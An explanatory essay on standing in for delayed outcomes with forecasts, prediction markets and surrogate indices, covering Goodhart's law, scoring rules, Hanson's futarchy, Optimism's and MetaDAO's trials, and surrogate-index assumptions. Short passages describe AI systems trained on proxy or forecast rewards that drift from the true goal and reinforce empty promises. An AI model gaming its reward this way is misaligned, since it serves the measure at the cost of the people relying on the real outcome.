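# AI forecasts and prediction markets as stand-in measures for delayed outcomes

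## Why forecasts are proposed as a target when outcomes come late

A delayed outcome is a result that people can observe only long after the decision that affects it, such as how today's preschool children will fare as adults or whether a pension scheme will be solvent in 2060. People who care about such an outcome and have to decide now need something else to guide their decisions. They usually use a proxy, a quantity that they measure or target in place of the one that matters. Less often, they use a forecast of the outcome itself, taken from a prediction market, a statistical model or an AI forecasting system, and prefer whichever option raises the forecast.

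A city deciding whether to pay for a year of preschool may want its four-year-olds to be doing well at about thirty, but it won't know whether they are for roughly 25 years. Earlier measures can miss the benefits. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) used the city's admissions lotteries to estimate the effect of its public preschools. Preschool raised high school graduation and college attendance and lowered juvenile incarceration. It had no detectable effect on state achievement test scores, so an official who judged the programme by those scores would have seen no reason to pay for it.

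If the city waits for the adult results, it will spend another 25 years making decisions about four-year-olds without them, and the results will describe a preschool from a generation earlier. It could instead rely on test scores and other early skills, on the assumption that Boston is unusual. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) tested how unusual it is by pooling 29 American programmes evaluated by random assignment, all of which had measured children's skills when the programme ended and followed up the same people as adults. The average skill gain was 0.14 standard deviations at the end of the programme and 0.06 one to two years later. The average adult effect was 0.04, which on the paper's conversion equals two or three percentage points of college enrolment. Boston's pattern, in which adult benefits appear without any earlier gain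 in test scores, therefore does not look typical.

But early gains poorly predicted which programmes would have larger effects in adulthood. When one programme's initial effect on skills was one standard deviation larger than another's, its adult effect was only 0.13 larger, an estimate not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). Excluding one programme, Perry Preschool, reduced the figure to 0.04. For skill effects measured one to two years after the programmes ended, the figure was 0.94. This might mean that a short wait makes skill effects much more informative, but it might also mean very little, because only 13 programmes had the data and the paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed.

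The remaining option is to get the best estimate available today of how these children will fare at thirty, and to fund the programmes that raise that estimate. The argument for this option relies on proxies having a weakness besides being rough.

### Goodhart's law and the correction argument

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity can be real rather than a fluke and still depend on the institutions of the period the data come from. For example, test scores may predict adult earnings well among children whose teachers had no special reason to drill them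 for tests, but paying teachers by the score gives them that reason.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail when it is used as a target. The mildest, called regressional, can occur without any misbehaviour. A measured score is a programme's true merit plus noise, so choosing the top scorers selects for luck as well as merit. If merit and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a programme that scores two units above average has an expected merit only one unit above average. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal fails. For example, an extra half-hour of reading practice may help a child, but six extra hours may not. The causal kind arises when the person in charge acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who trains general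 test-taking skill weakens the correlation between two tests, and one who alters the grades makes them useless. The adversarial kind arises when other people exploit the measure for their own aims. In a well-known story, possibly a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began farming cobras to collect the money.

Targeting a proxy is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally analyses how the expected value of the goal changes among cases with higher and higher proxy values. Under some conditions it rises to its maximum along with the proxy, while in the "strong" case it falls towards its minimum. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example in which the starting point determines whether maximising the proxy helps or harms. Two goods, x and y, matter equally, but the planner can measure only x, and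 resources limit the two together (2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20). If there are 3 units of each at the start, maximising x leads to about 4.25 units of x and none of y, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If there are 2 units of each at the start, the same policy leads to the same amounts, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The best attainable total is about 6.6, which requires equal amounts of both.

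A sensible reply to Goodhart's law is to use the proxy, keep watching the goal, and fix the proxy whenever the two diverge. Neth's planner could stop as soon as the total began to fall. Much ordinary management works this way. A shop that pays its staff by sales and then sees returned goods piling up can change the bonus next month. Even Christiano (2019), whose essay *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that pursue easily measured goals at the expense of more important ones, grants that people will manage for a while by spotting and improving bad proxies. He worries that this will become too hard as the systems grow more complex.

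Delay is a separate, simpler problem for the reply. A target can be corrected only after the goal is measured, so the number of corrections depends on how often that can happen. The shop can measure its goal every month, or about 300 times in 25 years. A city that adopts a test-score target in 2026 first learns how its preschoolers are doing at thirty in about 2051. If it then changes the target, it learns whether the change helped in about 2076. About 25 year-groups pass through the preschools before the first correction.

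It helps that the city can measure some results, such as high school graduation and juvenile incarceration, much earlier than the whole outcome. But these are also proxies. If the city starts to reward preschools or schools for graduation rates, it will have to follow graduates into later life to learn whether a diploma still predicts adult outcomes as well as it used to.

Advocates of forecasts hope to fill this gap. A forecaster who hears that teachers have begun drilling for the test can lower the estimate of students' adult welfare the same week, without waiting for the students to turn thirty. The forecast is still a proxy, but advocates hope it will reflect problems with the other proxies as soon as those problems become known.

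### Forecasts, scores and prices

A forecast here means a stated probability for an event, or a stated expectation for a quantity, that is definite enough to check later. "Preschool will help" is too vague to count, but "There is a 70% chance that more than half of this year's preschool intake will hold a college degree at thirty" is a forecast. Resolution is the official settling of the question, which determines forecasters' scores or payouts. It requires a rule and a source of facts, and either can cause problems. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes a market on the date of an Iranian strike on Israel, with more than $14 million at stake and a clause that excluded intercepted missiles. Much of that money came to depend on one war correspondent's short report that a warhead had hit open ground outside Jerusalem.

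Once a question has resolved, a formula can score the forecast against the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does reporting 50%. A formula is called a proper scoring rule if any report other than the true belief does worse on average. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. If the gap were not squared, the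 same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate.

A prediction market produces a probability through trading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain ten cents on each one she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side wants to trade further, and observers read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, describes such markets as a standing offer to pay anyone who can spot a bias in the price and correct it.

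A prediction market's price only approximates a probability. Fees distort prices, particularly for unlikely events, and over long periods interest does too. At 4% a year, a dollar due in 25 years is worth about 38 cents now, so a contract that pays a dollar if an event with a 70% chance happens would sell for about 26 cents, unless the market pays interest on the stakes. One has to undo this discount before reading the price as a probability.

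To compare two options, the city would need a forecast for each, which it could get from a pair of conditional markets. In a conditional market, the operator cancels all trades and returns the money unless a stated condition comes true. Suppose the city defines an index of adult welfare from 0 to 100, and a contract pays one cent per point. The condition in one market is that the city funds preschool, and in the other that it does not. If the prices are 62 and 58 cents respectively, then leaving interest aside, traders expect the index to be four points higher with the programme than without it. Once the council votes, the operator cancels the trades in the market whose condition was not met and lets the others stand.

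### Late, unobserved or disputed

Discussions of hard-to-measure goals often confuse three difficulties that need different remedies. One is that the outcome arrives late. Earnings at age thirty, for example, will eventually appear in tax records, so a forecaster who is willing to wait can be paid for a good prediction.

Some outcomes can never be observed, however long one waits, such as what a child who went to preschool would have earned had she stayed at home. A lottery for places solves this problem for groups, since the losers show on average what would have happened to the winners without preschool, but it works only for a programme that somebody runs. If the city turns preschool down, it will never learn how the children would have done with it. A forecaster's score must then be based on something other than the unobserved outcome.

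People may also disagree about what counts as the outcome, and more data does not settle whether adult welfare means income, health, contentment or staying out of prison. The 497 adult effects that Hart and colleagues collected cover drug and alcohol use, schooling, psychological wellbeing, employment, crime and other areas. The average adult benefit is 0.11 standard deviations if every measured effect counts separately, but 0.04 if each programme's effects are first combined into one average. Both are valid averages that weight the same effects differently. Hanson would have elected representatives define the measure of welfare. He thinks GDP might already be good enough, and that they could improve on it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment.

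A forecast mainly addresses the problem that outcomes arrive late. It can't determine what the city should want, and if the parties interpret the question's terms differently, they will also dispute what the forecast means.

### Advice, decision rule, training signal

How much a decision relies on the forecast depends on how people use it. It relies least when the forecast serves only as advice. Council members see the 62 and the 58, ask who has been trading and why, and vote as they think best. Hanson's *My Best Idea* (2026) describes decision markets this way, as speculative markets that "advise specific decisions" by estimating what would follow from each choice.

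The forecast can also determine the decision. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposed form of government, a policy becomes law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected national welfare. No official decides whether to act on the price, so anything that moves it, for good reasons or bad, also affects policy.

In the third use, forecasts serve as the reward for training an AI system by reinforcement learning. The system proposes plans, a forecaster estimates how each would turn out, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system towards the kind of plan that earns high estimates. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends treating a reward used in practice as a proxy for the true objective. According to the paper, pursuing the proxy can be expected to improve the true objective at first but make it worse past some point, and the paper finds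 this pattern in a wide range of simulated settings.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which differs greatly between the three uses. Suppose the forecaster overrates preschool plans that promise small classes, even when the promise is empty. A council that takes the forecasts as advice might consider four plans and never run into this error. If a decision rule selects plans by their forecasts, anyone who wants a plan adopted has a reason to look for the error. A training procedure that tries millions of plans can reinforce empty promises without anyone looking for the error.

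## Futarchy: choosing policies by market forecasts of measured welfare

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first wrote up futarchy in 2000 and later published it in a philosophy journal as *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013). His October 2007 draft of the paper rests the idea on three assumptions: democracies go wrong largely because they fail to use information that somebody has, speculative markets are the best general institutions known for collecting such information, and it is possible to tell afterward whether a nation has been rich and happy or poor and miserable. Hanson also argues that economists who recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher GDP should be willing to act on market estimates too, since traders can read the same studies and probably have a good reason if they disagree with one.

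Hanson doesn't claim that this shows futarchy would work. He compares himself to an engineer, willing to try a concept with a 5% chance of success if success would be worth thirty times the resources spent trying. He would test futarchy first in companies, then in government agencies. At a central bank, for example, the measure might combine growth, unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters, and three markets each week would determine whether interest rates rose, fell or stayed the same. A nation would change its constitution only after smaller trials had succeeded.

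### Defining and measuring welfare

Hanson calls the legislature's measure of national welfare "GDP+". In his simplest version, it is the average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year weighted a few percent less than the one before. Because of the square root, an extra billion dollars of GDP raises the measure less in a rich year than in a poor one.

A second version adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes, which makes the measure favour equality. If two groups of equal size have incomes of 64 and 36, the total is 8 + 6 = 14. If each group has 50, the total is about 14.14. Legislators could also include lifespan and culture, and give some weight to foreigners or animals.

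Government agencies would measure welfare afterwards. Large sums would depend on their figures, so Hanson suggests having several agencies collect similar data separately and taking the median. He mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that met its tonnage target for nails by making a few enormous ones. He would also protect the measure by barring traders from approving bills that substantially change how agencies measure welfare, and by letting courts strike down a definition of welfare that really mandates a specific policy, such as one that adds a huge bonus if the government builds a particular road.

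If each year counts 3% less than the last, the definition puts about half of the total weight on years after the first 23. Since the agencies could never finish an infinite sum, Hanson suggests stopping after perhaps twenty years and using the official welfare figure from that date in place of the rest.

### One bill, with prices

Suppose someone proposes a national preschool bill. Under Hanson's sample terms, she pays a $100,000 fee and gets back ten times that if the bill passes. Two conditional markets then open, "pass" and "fail", and traders in both buy and sell the same contract, a welfare asset. If the agencies eventually put welfare at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, each asset pays 0.55 of a share in a stock index fund.

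A bank issues the traded assets by giving anyone who deposits one index-fund share two contracts in exchange. One contract pays a fraction of the share equal to measured welfare, on a scale from zero to one, and the other pays the rest, so the bank takes no risk.

Ana thinks the preschool law would do a lot of good, so she buys 1,000 welfare assets from Carl in the "pass" market at 0.52 shares each, for 520 shares. Ben buys 1,000 in the "fail" market at 0.50, for 500 shares. If the prices stay there, traders expect welfare of 0.52 with the law and 0.50 without it.

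Someone has to write down in advance a rule for when 0.52 counts as "clearly" higher. Hanson's sample rule requires the gap to average at least twice the bid-ask spread (the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell) in both markets, in each of two consecutive weeks. With a spread of 0.002, a gap of 0.02 is easily large enough.

Hanson added a veto to deal with mistakes in the current definition of welfare. Another market estimates the bill's effect on welfare as legislators will define it later, perhaps in a year. If traders clearly expect the bill to lower welfare on that definition, it fails. Someone who notices that a bill exploits a mistake can bet that legislators will correct it within the year.

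If the preschool bill survives the veto, it becomes law at once. The operator cancels Ben's trade and returns what he and his seller put in. Ana's trade stands. If the agencies then publish a figure of 0.55, she receives 550 shares for her 520, so she gains 30 and Carl loses 30. If the figure is 0.48, Ana loses 40 shares and Carl gains them.

The Ethereum Foundation (2014) gives a similar example, in which a contract pays one dollar per trillion dollars of GDP in ten years' time. The contract trades at $24.94 in a market conditional on the government bailing out the banks and at $26.20 in a market conditional on no bailout. The government therefore doesn't bail out the banks, and the operator reverses the trades in the first market. In the example, holders in the second market receive $26.20 per contract after ten years, which is correct only if the forecast was exactly right. If GDP came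 to $25 trillion, holders who paid $26.20 would receive $25 and lose $1.20 per contract.

No contract in either example pays anyone for being right about the policy's effect. Ana made money because welfare turned out higher than 0.52 while the law was in force. The law may have helped, or the country may have struck oil. Ben would have learned what happened without the law, but he got his shares back instead. The gap between the two prices may also mislead because, as *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues, traders price welfare conditional on approval, not the welfare that approval causes.

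### Why the contracts don't pay cash

Contracts pay out in what Hanson calls the base asset. He recommends using shares in broad stock index funds or long-term government bonds that keep pace with inflation. Traders may have to leave their stakes in place for decades, and few would do so if the money earned nothing in the meantime.

Paying in cash would also make the prices harder to interpret, because traders would discount a payment due decades from now. At 4% interest over 25 years, the preschool prices would be about 0.195 and 0.188. The price with the bill would still be higher, but the gap would shrink from 0.02 to less than 0.008, making it harder to distinguish from trading noise. Index fund shares earn a return while traders wait, so traders would not need to discount a payment in shares this way.

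But the choice of base asset can distort prices in a different way. For example, there might be two equally likely futures: a boom, in which welfare is 0.6 and an index-fund share is worth $200, and a slump, in which welfare is 0.4 and a share is worth $100. Average welfare is 0.5. A contract that pays a fraction of a share equal to welfare is worth 0.6 × $200 = $120 in the boom and 0.4 × $100 = $40 in the slump, or $80 on average. A full share is worth $150 on average, so traders who care only about expected dollars will pay 80/150, or about 0.53 of a share, for the contract. This price overstates average welfare because shares are worth more when welfare is high.

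*Futarchy and Governance*, a guide from Helius, a company that serves developers on the Solana blockchain, warns against this kind of link. Its example is using Solana's own token to bet that the token's price will fall.

Inflation-indexed bonds avoid that distortion but leave another, which Hanson lists among his own objections. Investors generally value an extra dollar more in bad times than in good, so they demand a premium for holding assets that do badly in bad times. If a dollar in the slump matters twice as much to traders as a dollar in the boom, they will price a bond-based contract at (0.6 + 2 × 0.4)/3, or about 0.47, and so understate welfare.

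Hanson replies in one sentence that, ideally, the definition of welfare and the base asset would correct for the effect. For example, if the same traders use index-fund shares, the two distortions pull in opposite directions. With these numbers they cancel exactly, and the price is 0.5. Real distortions would cancel only roughly, and someone would have to estimate the remaining error.

A distortion that affects both markets equally does no harm, since the rule depends on the gap between their prices. But a bill that changes how welfare varies between good and bad times can distort the gap. Suppose a bill moves 0.05 of welfare from the boom to the slump and leaves the average at 0.5. The bond price rises from about 0.467 to 0.483, a gap almost as large as the one that passed the preschool bill. Some voters might welcome that kind of insurance, but they could include it openly in the welfare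 measure, as the square root partly does, rather than let it enter through the traders' preferences.

### Errors in the measure

Hanson concedes that under futarchy "speculators should raise measured welfare as much as possible", and that they can do so by raising welfare or by raising the error in its measurement. For example, two neighbours who look after their own children add nothing to GDP by doing so. If each pays the other $20,000 a year to look after the other's children, GDP rises by $40,000 and the children get much the same care. If GDP were the measure of welfare, a bill that subsidised such swaps could appear to raise welfare a lot. The ban on changing how agencies measure welfare wouldn't stop it, because the agencies would still measure GDP the same way.

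One of his two replies is that businesses have the same trouble when they set incentives for managers and salespeople, and that the problems "often seem to be manageable". But businesses can often notice the damage and change the target within months, which a government usually can't do when its measure stretches decades ahead. The veto helps if someone spots the childcare loophole and legislators are likely to close it within a year, but not if nobody notices the flaw for thirty years.

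Hanson also replies that the same danger arises whenever people use crude measures of welfare to choose policies. That is true, but futarchy would give people a reason to search much harder for policies that exploit the errors in those measures. A minister who reads that paid childcare swaps raise GDP can ignore it. Under futarchy, on Hanson's sample terms, someone who turns the idea into an approved bill can collect a million dollars, even if the bill raises measured welfare without improving actual welfare.

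In the bell-curve model of regressional Goodhart effects, half of an apparent gain is real on average if bills' real effects and their effects on measurement error vary equally. If the effects on error have three times the standard deviation of the real effects, the real effects account for a tenth of the variance, so a bill that appears to add 0.02 to welfare adds 0.002 on average. The expected real effect stays positive in this model only because the two effects are independent. When a bill raises the measure by drawing effort away from things the measure leaves out, the real effect can be negative.

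One objection to futarchy is that it would neglect whatever is hard to measure. Hanson compares this to a teacher who is paid by test scores and therefore neglects everything else. It can be better to pay such a teacher a flat salary, because teachers dislike having their pay depend on luck and nobody can see how hard they work. He argues that traders are close to indifferent to risk and do no hidden work that matters here, so their contracts can depend on very noisy measures. For example, if people care about beautiful city centres, independent commissions could rank them and the median ranking could go into the welfare measure.

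The reply works for noise but not for bias. If a commission is as likely to rank a city too high as too low, a trader's expected payment doesn't change, and she can spread her money over many bets. But if commissioners consistently overrate glass towers, traders will correctly predict high scores for bills that build them. The officials and teachers who carry out a law also respond to the measure. They are in the position of Hanson's teacher, and any law that pays them for measured results will have the same problem.

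Many bills would also have too small an effect on national welfare to show up in prices. One stadium, for example, won't visibly move GDP+. Hanson would let traders approve a general policy for all stadiums, which could then use its own markets and a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or stadium profits. This lets markets guide small decisions, but profits are a much poorer stand-in for what residents care about than the national measure.

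Extinction is a different problem. Nobody can collect on a bet afterwards, so traders will ignore futures in which everyone is dead. For example, a bill might raise welfare from 0.50 to 0.52 if humanity survives, but add a 5% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero welfare, the bill lowers expected welfare to 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.494. The market price is still 0.52, so the bill passes.

Hanson suggests ignoring the problem if the risk is small. Otherwise, the agencies could estimate afterwards how likely destruction had been and reduce measured welfare accordingly. If they decided that the bill had carried a 5% risk, they would publish 0.494 instead of 0.52, and traders who foresaw this would reject the bill. But traders would then be forecasting the agencies' opinion of the risk, and the agencies would have no way to observe whether it had been 5% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, expected welfare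 would be about 0.517 and the bill would deserve to pass.

### Can people vote on values alone?

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote in 2007 that he would bet against futarchy because he did not think values and beliefs "can be so easily separated". The preschool bill might illustrate his objection. A legislator wants to add the share of four-year-olds in preschool to the welfare measure, quite possibly without ever having separated her two reasons. She may value early schooling for its own sake, as part of a decent childhood. She may also believe that it makes people healthier and richer as adults, which is a belief about consequences that futarchy would leave to the traders.

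Hanson's design relies on courts to separate values from beliefs. Legislators may count an action as good or bad in itself, but courts must strike down a change to the measure if it too directly imposes a policy justified by other measurable outcomes. Judges would have to decide whether the preschool term expresses a value or a belief, and if Cowen is right, there will often be no good answer. If judges are lenient, legislators can put their favourite policies into the measure. Hanson accepts this as the worst case and says it would be something like ordinary democracy. That limits the harm, but it also makes futarchy's improvement over ordinary democracy depend on how well courts can tell values from beliefs.

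Cowen later made a broader complaint to the *Telegraph*, which Hanson answered in *Cowen Disses Futarchy*. Cowen said that prediction markets had a strong record but that he "wouldn't want to use them to run an entire government". Hanson replied that one could say the same of elected representatives, judges or any other institution, since all are simpler than the problems they deal with. This answers the charge that markets are too simple, but it is less convincing as a reply to Cowen's objection to having them run an entire government. As a reader pointed out under Hanson's post, most democracies don't let representatives run everything either, but combine them with appointed experts and some direct votes.

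People who accept the split between values and beliefs can still disagree about who should define the welfare measure. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson treats a legislature as the conservative choice and lists several others. One is for the government to make citizenship tradeable and define national welfare as the market value of all citizenships, land and other national assets. The government would then act like a landlord trying to maximise the rents from an apartment block. Agencies could read this measure off today's prices, which is an advantage, but it weights people's wishes by how much they can pay.

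Another option is to ask randomly chosen citizens to choose between two packages of statistics, say one with higher GDP and one with longer lives, and fit a formula to their answers. Or every citizen could submit a formula, and the government would combine them. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, has proposed that each citizen report once a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their life has gone, and that the total serve as the measure. This avoids arguments about how much health is worth in dollars. But a country could raise the total by adding people whose lives go only moderately well.

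Whichever method a country chooses, Hanson advises against changing the welfare measure often. Each bill creates contracts based on the measure in force at the time, and these contracts remain in circulation until agencies have measured everything they refer to. If a legislature amended its definition every month for twenty years, agencies would have to calculate 240 versions of welfare.

In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson contrasts his own scheme with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz's "predictocracy", in which traders forecast whether people will later approve of a decision. Predictocracy doesn't require a formula for national welfare, but the people who later judge the decision may know little more about its long-run results than the people who made it.

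### Optimism's grants contest

No country has tried futarchy, but some cryptocurrency organisations have tried parts of it. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, used forecasts to award grants. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest between forecasters and the Grants Council, the committee that normally chooses the recipients. Each side picked five projects from the same list of 22, and each project picked was to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token.

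The goal was to increase "total value locked", the dollar value of the cryptocurrency deposited in a project's software on Optimism and related networks. Forecasters used play money to trade on how much each project's deposits would grow in the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June if it received a grant. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Nearly nine in ten had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

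The forecasts were far too high. For the five winners they came to about $239 million, and a commenter on the findings put the actual growth at about $31 million. Optimism reports an overestimate of about $200 million. The contest only needed to rank the projects correctly, so a uniform overestimate would have done little harm. But the forecasters' top choice, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and finished with no deposits under the contest's definition. Only deposits in Rocket Pool itself counted, and Optimism thinks people confused these with deposits of Rocket Pool's token in other projects, which Rocket Pool was encouraging. The council had ranked Rocket Pool second, so the experts seem to have made the same mistake.

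Optimism suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because forecasters lost nothing by being wrong. They could win real rewards, but the scoring formula may have inflated forecasts further. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), percentage profit made up 75% of a forecaster's result and absolute profit the other 25%. A contest that rewards large percentage gains and doesn't punish losses gives people a reason to gamble. People who wanted a project to win its grant could also push up its forecast.

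Deposits in the forecasters' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. Both sides chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference comes from the other three projects on each side, and mostly from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth. The forecasters picked the two best performers among all the projects either side chose, but also the worst. With so few projects, one can't tell whether the forecasters were more skilful or just more willing to pick projects with extreme results.

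The council also disputes that the comparison with it was fair. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, it objects that its members had to predict deposits without knowing how projects planned to use the grants, although judging such plans is their main work. Optimism answers that the council was free to run its usual application process. One commenter suggested comparing the forecasters with a random selection instead, which would at least show whether they had done better than chance.

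A bigger departure from Hanson's design was that Optimism ranked projects by how much they were forecast to grow with a grant, whereas Hanson's rule depends on the difference between the results with and without the policy. Suppose one project will grow by $40 million whether or not it gets a grant, while a second will grow by $15 million with the grant and $5 million without it. Optimism's ranking would favour the first project, even though the grant would add $10 million to the second and nothing to the first.

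Something like this may have happened in Optimism's trial. Its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compares projects on either side of the cut-off to test whether the grants increased deposits at all. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201, but only the fifth received a grant. The grants seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how each project's deposits had been changing before the grant. The estimate was still positive, and with five funded projects and seventeen unfunded ones, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the trial offers no good evidence that the forecasters directed money to where it would make a difference.

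Deposits are also a poor measure of welfare. Their dollar value rises when cryptocurrency prices rise, even if nobody deposits anything, and people can move money in from another network without anyone being better off. Optimism took the measure from its goals for that season. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people may determine the values built into a futarchy decision, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

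### MetaDAO and the price of a token

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, uses real-money markets to make binding decisions. It serves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens and govern through rules written in software. A proposal might be to spend from the treasury or to hire someone. Traders buy and sell the organisation's token in two conditional markets, and the proposal passes if the average price is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes the token price as a rough proxy for a company's welfare.

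This closely resembles Hanson's scheme for companies, in which traders would trade a firm's stock on condition that it dismissed its chief executive. If the stock was clearly worth more with the executive gone, the board would have to act. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson urged critics to consider this simpler case first. His critic replied that company shares are a poor guide to futarchy's long-term markets, which he thought would mostly collect guesses.

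MetaDAO started in November 2023 and has handled at least 96 proposals from 14 organisations. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reports that many Solana users had heard of MetaDAO but few had adopted it until Sanctum, a financial start-up, moved its governance there. Sanctum's first market drew more than 200 trades in three hours. MetaDAO earned $2.51 million in fees in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. By then it had also begun to set aside part of the trading funds of newly launched projects for their decision markets, which should make it easier to trade on a proposal without moving the price much.

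These figures show that people will use such markets, but not that the decisions were good. Judging that would require some idea of how the organisations would have done had they decided differently. Blockworks reports that any three of a group of six key-holders can together remove or cancel proposals, so the markets do not have complete control over decisions.

The 3% rule also limits what the markets can decide. As Blockworks observes, traders won't expect a new mascot to change the value of a token, so a proposal for one would fail even if it were popular. An organisation could lower the threshold, but ordinary price movements would then determine the outcome of more of its proposals.

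Both trials avoid the long wait that futarchy would require. Optimism's forecasters learned the result after 84 days, less than a hundredth of 25 years. MetaDAO's traders don't have to wait for a result at all. Once a proposal passes, a buyer in the "pass" market owns ordinary tokens, which she can sell the same day. Their price may reflect expectations about the distant future, but no agency later measures the outcome and pays her accordingly. The price also reflects only what the token is worth to its buyers. A proposal to double users' fees could raise the token's price by 3% while leaving every user worse off, and it would pass under MetaDAO's rule.

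## Predicting a late outcome from earlier measurements

Optimism and MetaDAO avoided a long wait by choosing goals they could measure within weeks or read off a price. Another option, which needs no traders, is to keep the distant goal and predict it from early measurements, using records of people whose late outcomes are already known. Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out the best-known version in *The Surrogate Index* (2025), first circulated in 2016.

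Medical researchers call an early measurement that stands in for a later one a "surrogate", as when tumour size stands in for survival. A surrogate index combines several surrogates into a single prediction of the late outcome. To build one, an analyst fits a regression that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, using older records that contain both. The analyst then uses the regression to predict the late outcome for everyone in a new experiment that has only early measurements so far. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average predictions for the experiment's two arms.

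Suppose an experiment finds that a job-training programme adds an average of 0.5 quarters of employment in the first six quarters. In older records, each extra quarter of employment in that period was associated with 1.2 more years in work afterwards. The index therefore predicts that the programme will add 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 years in work after that period. With two or more early measurements, such as reading and mathematics scores, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results, without having to judge how much a gain in one matters compared with a gain in the other.

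### Three assumptions

The prediction equals the true long-run effect if three assumptions hold. In these assumptions, A is the treatment, S is the early measurements, Y is the late outcome, X is a person's characteristics before the treatment, and G is the data set the person belongs to (the old records or the new experiment). The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among people who are alike in".

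- Unconfoundedness: A ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X in the experiment, where S(1) and Y(1) are a person's results with the treatment and S(0) and Y(0) the results without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: A ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. Once the early measurements are known, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. No effect may bypass the early measurements.
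- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early measurements go with the same late outcomes in the old records and in the new experiment.

The index itself is E[Y | S, X] in the old records, the average late outcome of people with given early measurements and characteristics.

Surrogacy can fail when a programme works through something that nobody measured early. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller classes, which may raise earnings through social and emotional skills that tests don't capture. The Boston preschools are probably a similar case. They had no detectable effect on test scores, so an index built only from those scores would have predicted no benefit.

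But surrogacy can also fail when a programme has no effect that bypasses the early measurements. Suppose the training programme only moved hiring forward. Out of every 100 participants, 25 start work two quarters sooner, and all of them would have found work within the first six quarters anyway. That adds 50 quarters of work per 100 people, or 0.5 quarters each, which matches what the experiment found. From the seventh quarter on, everyone's working life is the same as it would have been without the programme, so the true later effect is zero, but the index still predicts 0.6 years.

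The index is wrong here because many of the people who worked early in the older records had skills, good health or contacts that got them a job quickly and also kept them in work for years. The programme changed when people were hired, but not their skills, health or contacts. If a participant and a member of the control group each worked four of the first six quarters, the index predicts the same number of later years in work for both. But if the participant would have worked only two of those quarters without the programme, they can expect 2.4 fewer later years in work than the control group member.

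Randomising the programme doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't randomise who finds work early. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes lead surrogate methods to overestimate long-run effects. They can also produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases customers' short-term engagement but reduces the number who stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for data with hidden common causes.

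Comparability can fail because the old records are out of date. Any estimate of how a five-year-old's skills relate to life at thirty must come from people who were five at least 25 years ago, and schools and jobs have changed since. Old records can also come from a different kind of programme. Athey and colleagues imagine an analyst who learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. The analyst then applies this to clickbait, which raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the resulting overestimate of purchases, because clickbait has less effect on that time.

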